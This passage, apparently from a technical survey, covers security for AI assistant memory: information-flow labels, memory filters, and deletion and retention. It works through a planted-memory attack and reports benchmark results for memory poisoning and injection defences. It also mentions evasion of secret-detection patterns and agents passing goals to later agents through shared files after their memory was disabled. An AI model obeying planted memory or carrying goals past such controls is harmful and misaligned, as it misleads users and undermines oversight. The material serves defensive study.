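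On 1,200 questions from an outside benchmark, failures fell by 6.7 percentage points with whole entries and by 8.8 with split ones, compared with inserting every memory unchanged. In a separate set of tests, the share of answers that used a memory in an unrelated area fell by 29.5 points for one model and 15.0 for another, with no reliable improvement for a third. However, the assistant's failures to use a preference it should have used rose by 7.6 points with whole entries and 5.3 with split ones.

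Presenting the same admitted memories in a different layout made no reliable difference, although the researchers tested only two layouts. The limits of presentation were clearest when a stored claim contradicted evidence in the question. The claim misled the model in 91.7 per cent of cases when the software inserted every memory unchanged, and in at least 82 per cent under every layout and admission policy that left it in the context. Without memory, the model was never misled by the claim.

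Filtering memories for relevance did little better, with a failure rate on questions of fact of 45.5 per cent, compared with 45.2 per cent without the filter. This is understandable, since a misleading memory is usually on the right topic. One model graded all the answers. The better design missed the researchers' preset target of cutting failures by at least ten points while losing no more than three points elsewhere.

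A leak here means that Alice's own memory appears in the wrong task, which is less serious than Bob seeing her salary. And if the assistant forgets that Alice likes short emails, she can tell it again in a few seconds. A company can therefore let a model judge which of her preferences apply, while using a fixed comparison of names to decide who may see her payroll note.

### Labels that follow information through a task

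The first three controls stop at the edge of the context. They determine whether a note may enter, but not what may happen to a text that the assistant writes after reading it. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of information and works out a label for everything derived from it. A simple label has two parts, the set of people who may receive the information, $R$, and whether the assistant may act on it, $t$, with 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted. When two pieces combine, the result takes the stricter value of each:

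$$(R_1, t_1) \sqcup (R_2, t_2) = (R_1 \cap R_2,\ \min(t_1, t_2))$$

Suppose Alice asks the assistant to read a secret email from her manager, Frank, about planned redundancies. The email's label is ({Alice, Frank}, 1). She then asks the assistant to check a public web page for hotel prices for a staff meeting. The page's label is (everyone, 0), because anybody could have written instructions into it. Under the company's rules, the assistant can send information only to people in $R$, and it must ask before making a booking unless $t$ is 1.

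| What the context contains | Send the hotel prices to Bob | Book a room without asking |
|---|---|---|
| The email | No prices to send | Yes |
| The web page | Yes | No |
| Both | No | No |

With both the email and the web page in the context, the label is ({Alice, Frank}, 0). The assistant can't send Bob the prices, even though they are public, because its message might reveal something from the email. It can't book a room, as Frank's email asked, because the web page might have influenced the choice. The harness resends the history with every call, so everything the assistant writes for the rest of the session has the same label, and it can do very little except talk to Alice and Frank.

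The label is correct in that the software can't rule out either influence, but most of what it blocks is harmless. Silverlock's Trust Ratchet, which withdraws permissions once an agent has read protected data, has the same weakness in a simpler form.

Labeling each memory entry separately reduces the problem. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory in which each item has its own label for trust and policy, and anything the assistant makes from an item inherits its label. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), each entry records its owner, who may see it, its sources and, optionally, how far to trust it. The software can then keep items outside the context and give each model call only the ones it needs. For example, one call reads the web page and returns the prices with the label (everyone, 0), while another reads the email. The prices can go to Bob because the call that produced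 them had no access to the email.

The separation has to happen before the model reads, because if one call receives both items, nobody can tell afterwards which words depended on which source. Liu applies the same principle to stored summaries. Where possible, the system writes a separate summary for each audience. Where the material can't be separated, the summary's audience is the intersection of the source audiences, so a summary that draws on the hiring plan and the payroll figures is for Alice only. In eight matched test cases, all the summaries with intersected audiences stayed available to the people entitled to them, whereas a blanket rule against mixed summaries left none available. Liu's assistant has an owner who belongs to every audience, so every summary has at least one reader. In Alice's company, nobody would be permitted to read a summary that combined a private note from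 Alice with one from Bob.

Separate calls add overhead and don't help when a task needs both items. If Alice wants a hotel that suits the meeting Frank describes, the recommendation depends on both a secret and an untrusted page. Its strict label is therefore correct, and someone then has to relax it.

### Who may relax a label

Relaxing a label can mean letting more people receive the information, which security researchers call declassification, or treating the information as safe to act on, which they call endorsement. The model can't be allowed to make either decision, because the web page could contain an instruction to declare the email public, and the labels would be pointless if the model could carry it out.

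In Liu's design, an authenticated person declassifies an item by making a grant, which covers only that item and one exact audience. Stored text can't create grants, and models can't edit them. Separate grants can't be combined to reach a larger audience. If Alice shares a note with Bob and separately with Carol, a conversation that includes all three still can't use it, because she never approved that audience. A grant for a note also doesn't cover a summary of it, since the summary might outlast the grant.

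The person who relaxes a label should have the authority to release the information by other means. Carol can read the payroll summary, but that gives her no right to let Bob read it. Alice can share it only as far as the company lets payroll staff share such figures. Zhou and Zhang note that such mechanisms depend on settling who has the authority to make exceptions, which the company must decide because software can't.

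Endorsement requires a person or program that can check the content. Alice could confirm the hotel's price on the hotel's own site. Ordinary code can check simple values. If it accepts a price only as a number between 50 and 500, the price cannot contain an instruction. Free text is harder to check, since a person who skims a page may miss what an attacker has hidden in it.

If one label covers the whole session, Alice is asked to relax it whenever the assistant wants to send Bob something harmless, and she may soon approve these requests as automatically as the testers who let dangerous commands through. If each entry has its own label, most harmless messages need no decision from her, and requests to relax a label are rare enough for her to read.

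## Deciding what is stored, for how long, and how it is deleted

A filter on recall has to work in every session that might retrieve a note. If the assistant never stored the note, or somebody has since deleted it, there is nothing to filter. Suppose Alice's session takes place on 31 October. After sending the summary, the assistant proposes to remember this:

> October payroll came to $412,000. Alice wants figures rounded to whole dollars. The archive key is (a long string of letters and digits). Until 15 November, payroll questions go to Frank.

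The four sentences would enter memory as one record, but they need different treatment.

### Whether to store it

The archive key should never enter memory, and software can often recognise a key by its form. The payroll total is harder to recognise because it looks like any other sum of money and is confidential only because of its source.

Agent Memory Guard, an open-source program from OWASP, sits between an agent and its memory and checks every read and write. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, it checks for injected instructions, secrets and personal data, changes to protected entries, and records of unusual size. A policy file determines whether it allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks the record. In a benchmark of 40 attacks and 15 harmless samples, it caught 37 attacks (92.5 per cent) and raised no false alarms. It caught all the injected instructions and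 changes to protected entries, 83 per cent of the sensitive data and 80 per cent of the oversized records.

Both secrets that it missed were slightly longer than its patterns allowed. One was a GitHub token with 37 characters after the prefix instead of 36, and the other was a Google key with 38 instead of 35. Requiring exact lengths prevents false alarms on random strings, but the patterns go out of date when a provider changes its format. A company's own archive key might not match any pattern. The benchmark is also small. Two misses and a detection rate of 83 per cent imply about 12 cases of sensitive data, and no false alarms in 15 samples is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 18 per cent.

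Tests of deliberate evasion were planned but had not been run when Help Net Security reported these results. The rules are public, so an attacker could try to evade them by encoding a key, splitting it up or using lookalike letters. Evasion matters less for Alice's key, because nobody is trying to hide it. The results also predate version 0.3.0, for which the project's leader promised looser patterns. Lin and colleagues list a version 0.3.1 from August 2026.

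With redaction, the software could replace the key with a placeholder and store the other three sentences. Lin and colleagues describe MemPrivacy, a system that makes these replacements on the user's device. The list for reversing them also stays there, so the cloud service receives the placeholders but not the original values.

The assistant could ask Alice before storing the payroll total. She would see the exact text and could remove the figure, but she would soon tire of being asked after every session. The company could instead store only what a user explicitly asks the assistant to keep, though that would lose some useful preferences.

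### Sorting private facts before writing

A shared assistant also has to decide whose memory a note goes into. *Who Remembers What?* tests MIXUA, a system that makes part of this decision before a model writes any notes. MIXUA splits each task's record into a reusable stream and a protected stream and gives them to separate writers. The software labels each note by its stream instead of relying on the writer's judgement, so notes from the protected stream can go only into their owner's memory.

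To test this, *Who Remembers What?* gave five synthetic users private facts and planted those facts in files where agents were working. One file, `form.txt`, was a half-completed loan application. What counted as private differed between users and was based on real answers to a privacy survey. Agents opened a planted file in 11 to 26 per cent of attempts. In three of the four versions of MIXUA, none of about 18,000 checks found a planted private fact in memory that other users could read. The fourth version had four such cases, about 0.02 per cent, and had none when a periodic review of the store was added.

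This is a good result, but several features of the test helped produce it. The design bars protected notes from shared memory, so a leak requires a mistake in the initial split. In most attempts, the agent never opened a planted file. The researchers searched for exact wording and had a model check only a 20 per cent sample, so they could have missed some paraphrased facts.

Preferences leaked more often than private facts. In 0.9 to 4.8 per cent of checks, one user's document preferences turned up in another user's memory. MIXUA would also be awkward for Alice, because her payroll total belongs to the payroll team, and a note in MIXUA can belong to one user or to everyone, but not to a group.

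### What to record about its source

The note planted through Bob's email read "Payroll summaries also go to the external auditor". If it had begun "A supplier's email claims that", the assistant would have had a reason to doubt it. Summaries often leave out the source to save space, and the claim then reads like company policy. A summary can also make a claim sound more certain. In a study cited by Lin and colleagues, agents sometimes recorded a user's claim more confidently than the user had stated it. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

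The usual rule for preventing this is that a derived note can have no more authority than its least authoritative source:

$$\alpha(d) = \min_{s \in S(d)} \alpha(s)$$

Here $d$ is the derived note, $S(d)$ is everything the model had in its context when it wrote the note, and $\alpha$ is the level of authority. The rule counts the whole context for the same reason information-flow labels do.

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to individual claims. It distinguishes five kinds of claim, from least to most able to affect an agent's conduct: description, attribute (a fact about someone or something), preference, rule and permission. A claim's authority is the highest kind its source can establish. Anything a user types can establish a permission, but a file, email or web page can establish only a description of what it contains. The claim then counts as whichever is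 lower, its kind or its authority.

| Stored claim | Source | Kind | Authority | Can serve as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice wants rounded figures | Alice | Preference | Permission | Preference |
| Carol likes tables | Alice | Description | Permission | Description |
| Payroll came to $412,000 | Spreadsheet | Attribute | Description | Description |
| Summaries also go to the auditor | Supplier's email | Rule | Description | Description |

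When Alice asks for the November summary, a model determines what kind of claim her request needs. If the request needs a rule about recipients, the software withholds the auditor note. If Bob asks what the supplier wrote, the software can use the same note to answer him. A further check blocks any tool call containing an address or other identifier that comes only from claims with too little authority.

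If the model extracted Alice's own preference with a spreadsheet in its context, the rule would downgrade that preference to a description. When users ask SAFE-Mem to store something, it therefore extracts it only from their own words.

### What SAFE-Mem prevents and what it keeps

Li and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem on MPBench, a benchmark with 3,241 attack cases and 2,999 harmless ones. They compared it with TMA-NM, a defence that withholds everything derived from outside content. In the table, recall is the share of users' explicit requests to remember something for which the agent later gave the correct answer.

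| Model | Attacks succeeding: no defence | SAFE-Mem | TMA-NM | Recall: no defence | SAFE-Mem | TMA-NM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 75.9% | 86.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 79.5% | 85.9% | 9.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 71.5% | 84.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 78.3% | 83.1% | 2.0% |

TMA-NM blocked slightly more attacks on most models but lost nearly everything users had asked it to keep, because most of those requests arrived alongside outside content. SAFE-Mem stored the injected claim in 57.6 per cent of attack cases with GPT-4o-mini, but the claim reached the later context in only 2.8 per cent. When the researchers let such claims through with a warning label, the attack success rate rose from 6.2 to 19.6 per cent.

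The researchers also rewrote every attack to take advantage of knowing the design, for example by making a document look as if the account owner had signed it. The success rate rose by at most 1.4 percentage points. A forged signature doesn't change the channel through which the document arrived.

They also ran the MINJA attack on EHRAgent, in which one user plants records that lead the agent to the wrong patient. The agent still drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4 per cent of questions, but the check on tool calls stopped all of it from running. Separate stores also stopped the attack, but they lost 71.4 per cent of the memories that ordinary questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0 per cent for SAFE-Mem.

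SAFE-Mem was weaker when documents only suggested something about the user. Agents still stated the suggestion as fact in about half of these cases, compared with 54 to 65 per cent without a defence. The system also assumes that the software records each input's channel correctly, and it doesn't protect against someone persuading the user to endorse a bad claim. A language model judged the answers and agreed with human labels 83.5 per cent of the time, so small differences between defences are unreliable.

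It doesn't protect confidentiality either. Any user may ask what a source contained, so the agent could tell Bob the payroll total as a description of the source. Alice's company would also need the audience rule.

### A gate for remembered values

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, are stricter, trusting only what the user types or confirms. The model that plans and calls tools can't read untrusted memory and receives opaque references instead. A separate model with no tools searches the memory. Before a remembered value can reach a sensitive tool, a person or another model must accept it at a confirmation gate, which displays the exact value, its source and the user's instruction.

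If the assistant tried to mail the summary to an address from memory, Alice would first see the auditor's address and the supplier's email it came from, instead of discovering the address later in the mail log. Jiang and colleagues prove that a sensitive tool receives only values the user typed or confirmed for that tool. They checked the proof for a single user with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The proof assumes that the software labels sources correctly and displays values faithfully, and it doesn't show that users make good decisions about which values to confirm.

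They tested the gate with Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which text planted in one session triggers an attack in a later one. When models decided what the gate accepted, no attack succeeded on any of the four agent models. Without a defence, attacks on agents with an ordinary search-based memory succeeded at rates of 0, 10, 20 and 80 per cent. With a gate that accepted everything, attacks succeeded on only two of the models, at 10 per cent each, so much of the protection came from keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. Nobody has yet tested attacks designed to fool the models that make the gate's decisions.

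PerMIT's usefulness depended on what made the gate's decisions. The usefulness score falls to zero if any of seven capabilities is missing. PerMIT scored 86 to 96 per cent with perfect decisions, 79 to 90 per cent when the agent's own model decided, and 50 to 80 per cent with two small models. Undefended search-based memory scored 54 to 99 per cent. PerMIT also read memory differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect on usefulness.

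A confirmation in PerMIT stays valid after the task that prompted it. It is tied to one exact value and one tool, but not to a task, a purpose, a time or the other values in the call. If Alice confirms Carol's address for one message and a table of salaries for a message to Frank, the assistant could later send the table to Carol without asking. This is a narrower form of the weakness in an "always allow" rule, and a company should add an expiry and tie each confirmation to its task.

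Alice's payroll total would need at least the following record, whichever system the company used:

```json
{
  "text": "October payroll came to $412,000",
  "source": "October payroll spreadsheet",
  "can_serve_as": "description",
  "audience": ["alice"],
  "derived_from": ["tool-result-17"],
  "grant": "payroll-31-october",
  "purpose": "summary for Carol"
}
```

The software should fill in these fields from its own logs, because a model that omits a deadline from a note may also omit a source.

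### When it expires

The grant Alice gave at ten o'clock had seven parts, none of which covered what the assistant could keep. The assistant's access to the folder ends at eleven, but that doesn't determine when the note should be deleted.

A common policy is to delete every note after a set time. The table shows how a 30-day limit would affect the assistant's material from 31 October.

| Stored material | What should end its use | Effect of a 30-day limit |
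|---|---|---|
| Alice wants rounded figures | Alice changes her mind | The assistant forgets it while it is still correct |
| Payroll came to $412,000 | The reader loses payroll access | A former payroll clerk may see it for up to 30 days |
| Working copy of the salaries | The summary goes out at 10:25 | It remains for 30 days without a purpose |
| Questions go to Frank until 15 November | 15 November arrives | It misdirects people for 15 days |

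A shorter limit would lose Alice's preference sooner, and a longer one would make the other three problems worse. A time limit depends only on a note's age, but these notes stop being suitable for different reasons.

An old note may be out of date, so the software should check it against a current source before the assistant relies on it, but it may not need to delete the note. Lin and colleagues point out that a former policy can be the right material for a historical audit even if it is the wrong guide for today's task. Similarly, a total recorded for October will still be correct next year, as long as nobody presents it as the latest figure.

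When someone loses access to a note's source, the software should withhold the note from that person but keep it for those who still have access, since it may still be accurate and useful to them. If a clerk leaves payroll and later returns, she should be able to read the note again. Lin and colleagues propose testing both the loss and the restoration of access, because an assistant may also keep refusing a clerk whose access the company has restored.

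The software should delete stored material once it has served its purpose, even if the material is recent and the reader is authorized to see it. For example, it should delete the working copy of the salaries when Carol's summary is sent. To do this, the software needs a record of the material's purpose and a reliable signal that the task has ended. That signal is often hard to get.

Some systems keep the notes that they use most often or most recently. Lin and colleagues warn that such schemes may keep an attacker's entries while discarding legitimate ones. For example, a planted instruction that is retrieved at every payroll would rank highly for use.

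An explicit end date works only if the stored note includes it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with payment instructions valid until 30 June. An agent stores the account details as a supplier preference but drops the date, and on 13 July it pays an invoice into the obsolete account. The sentence about Frank carries a similar risk, so the software should copy "15 November" into a separate field and enforce it there.

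### What deletion has to reach

On 7 November Alice tells the assistant to forget the October total. Deleting the note leaves the figure in several other places.

| Place | What remains | What deletion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The spreadsheet, as a tool result | Removing that result |
| Other notes | "Payroll rose in October" | Finding notes derived from the total |
| Search index | The passage and its embedding | Removing both |
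| Workspace | The draft summary | Deleting the file |
| Running session | A working summary or cached state | Rebuilding the context without the figure |
| Backups | Everything as it was earlier | Reapplying the deletion after any restore |
| Logs | The text of requests and results | A separate deletion rule |

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a passage in a vector index. Nobody can read the payroll total directly from the passage's embedding, but a search can use the embedding to find the passage if a copy of it survives.

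Derived notes are the hardest to find when data must be deleted. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that records every source the writer of a note could see and encrypts each note so that deleting one source makes everything derived from it unreadable. The more the writer sees at once, the more notes a deletion removes. When users deleted 1 per cent of conversation turns, the system lost 73.0 per cent of its derived notes if the writer had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8 per cent if it had worked with four turns at a time. Answer quality, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn notes.

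A short calculation explains most of the difference. If a note depends on $n$ turns and users delete each turn with probability $p$, the chance of losing the note is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$, this is 3.9 per cent for four turns and 63 per cent for a hundred. Deletion is therefore much less destructive when each summary covers only a few turns. The system can also regenerate a lost summary from the remaining turns.

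Restoring a backup can undo a deletion. Suppose the company discovers the planted auditor note on 10 November and restores its memory from a copy made on 5 November. The note disappears if the attacker planted it after the 5th, but the total that Alice deleted on the 7th comes back. Lin and colleagues therefore define a correct restore as the old state with all current deletions and access rules applied. The company has to keep its list of deletions outside the backup, or the restore will erase the list.

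### Testing whether it is gone

An empty search result is weak evidence of deletion. The survey by Lin and colleagues includes two benchmarks that test further. MemCut tests ordinary retrieval separately from what a model can reconstruct when given the surviving records directly. AfterDeleteBench compares a system that stored and deleted something with one that never had it. If the deleted information was a common salary, both systems might guess it, so only the difference between their results shows what the earlier exposure added. AfterDeleteBench tests whether the information can be reconstructed, whether it gets back into memory and whether it appears in a later session.

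A record may continue to influence an agent after it is deleted. In one study of agents that learn reusable skills from their own work, removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. Similarly, a payroll assistant's mistaken way of calculating totals could survive in a procedure after the company deletes the note it came from.

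Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could clean up their own memory, running 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Malicious material persisted in memory in 84.2 per cent of runs. The agents then received a neutral request that did not identify the harmful note. In 56.1 per cent of the runs with poisoned memory, they removed or neutralised the material without losing any required harmless memory. In the rest, they removed too little, too much, or both. The test examined the stored records, so it doesn't show whether the deleted material still affected later answers.

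A deletion claim should specify how much exposure remains and how somebody tested it. For a deleted item $X$, Lin and colleagues express this as

$$\Pr_{q \sim Q_X}[\text{Expose}_X(q, F_X(M)) = 1] \leq \varepsilon$$

$F_X(M)$ is the memory after the deletion, $Q_X$ is the chosen set of test questions, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable chance that a question recovers the item. If Alice's company asks 300 independently chosen questions and none recovers the total, the true recovery rate for such questions is probably below 1 per cent. Questions of another kind might still recover it. The testers should also block the assistant's access to the payroll folder, because otherwise it could read the total there instead of recalling it from memory.

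### Settings that make these decisions

Commercial assistants usually present these choices to users as settings, and settings with similar names can control different kinds of storage. A temporary chat keeps a conversation out of later recall, but the provider may keep a copy for a time. If Alice had used a temporary chat, her figures should not appear in Bob's session, but the draft would remain in the workspace unless the setting also covered files.

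Project-only memory limits an agent's recall to a single project, much as Claude Tag gives each private channel its own memory store. This keeps payroll notes out of a marketing project, but Bob can still see them if he is a member of the payroll project.

An administrator's retention setting may control transcripts without affecting saved notes, and a stated deletion period may begin only when a user deletes something. A company comparing products should therefore ask which of the places in the deletion table each setting covers, when the deletion period starts and whether backups follow the same schedule. Staff can also use the marker test for shared containers here, by storing a harmless phrase, deleting it and looking for it again after the stated period.

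### Records for investigators

The strongest objection to deleting records promptly is that investigators need them. If the company had erased the auditor note, Bob's email and both transcripts, nobody could explain why the assistant sent salaries to a stranger. An attacker could also use a deletion request to remove evidence.

But this is a reason to keep logs, not to keep old material in the agent's memory. The software around the model can write to a log that the agent isn't allowed to open. The log would record that a session read a certain email, wrote a certain note and later retrieved it before sending a message. An investigator could follow that chain without needing the salaries. Lin and colleagues also note that dependency records don't need to contain the deleted content.

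The separation has to hold in practice. In tests by Cerruti and colleagues, a summarising model read an agent's activity log and turned some entries into permissions. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers disabled the agents' memory, but some agents still passed goals to later ones through shared files. A log in the assistant's workspace could carry goals in the same way.

Keeping a log out of the agent's reach protects it from the agent, but not from the people who can open it. A complete log of Alice's session contains a second copy of the payroll. Replacing each salary with an ordinary hash wouldn't help much, because a computer can in seconds hash every whole-dollar amount up to a million and look for a match. A hash made with a secret key is safer, as long as the company stores the key separately from the log.

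An investigator has to read a planted instruction to find out what it made the assistant do, so the company should move a suspected attack to quarantine before deleting it from memory. It has much less reason to preserve Alice's figures, since the payroll folder still contains them. A reasonable policy would keep the record of who read, wrote and sent what for a long time. It would store the contents under separate access and keep them only briefly, unless an investigation is open.
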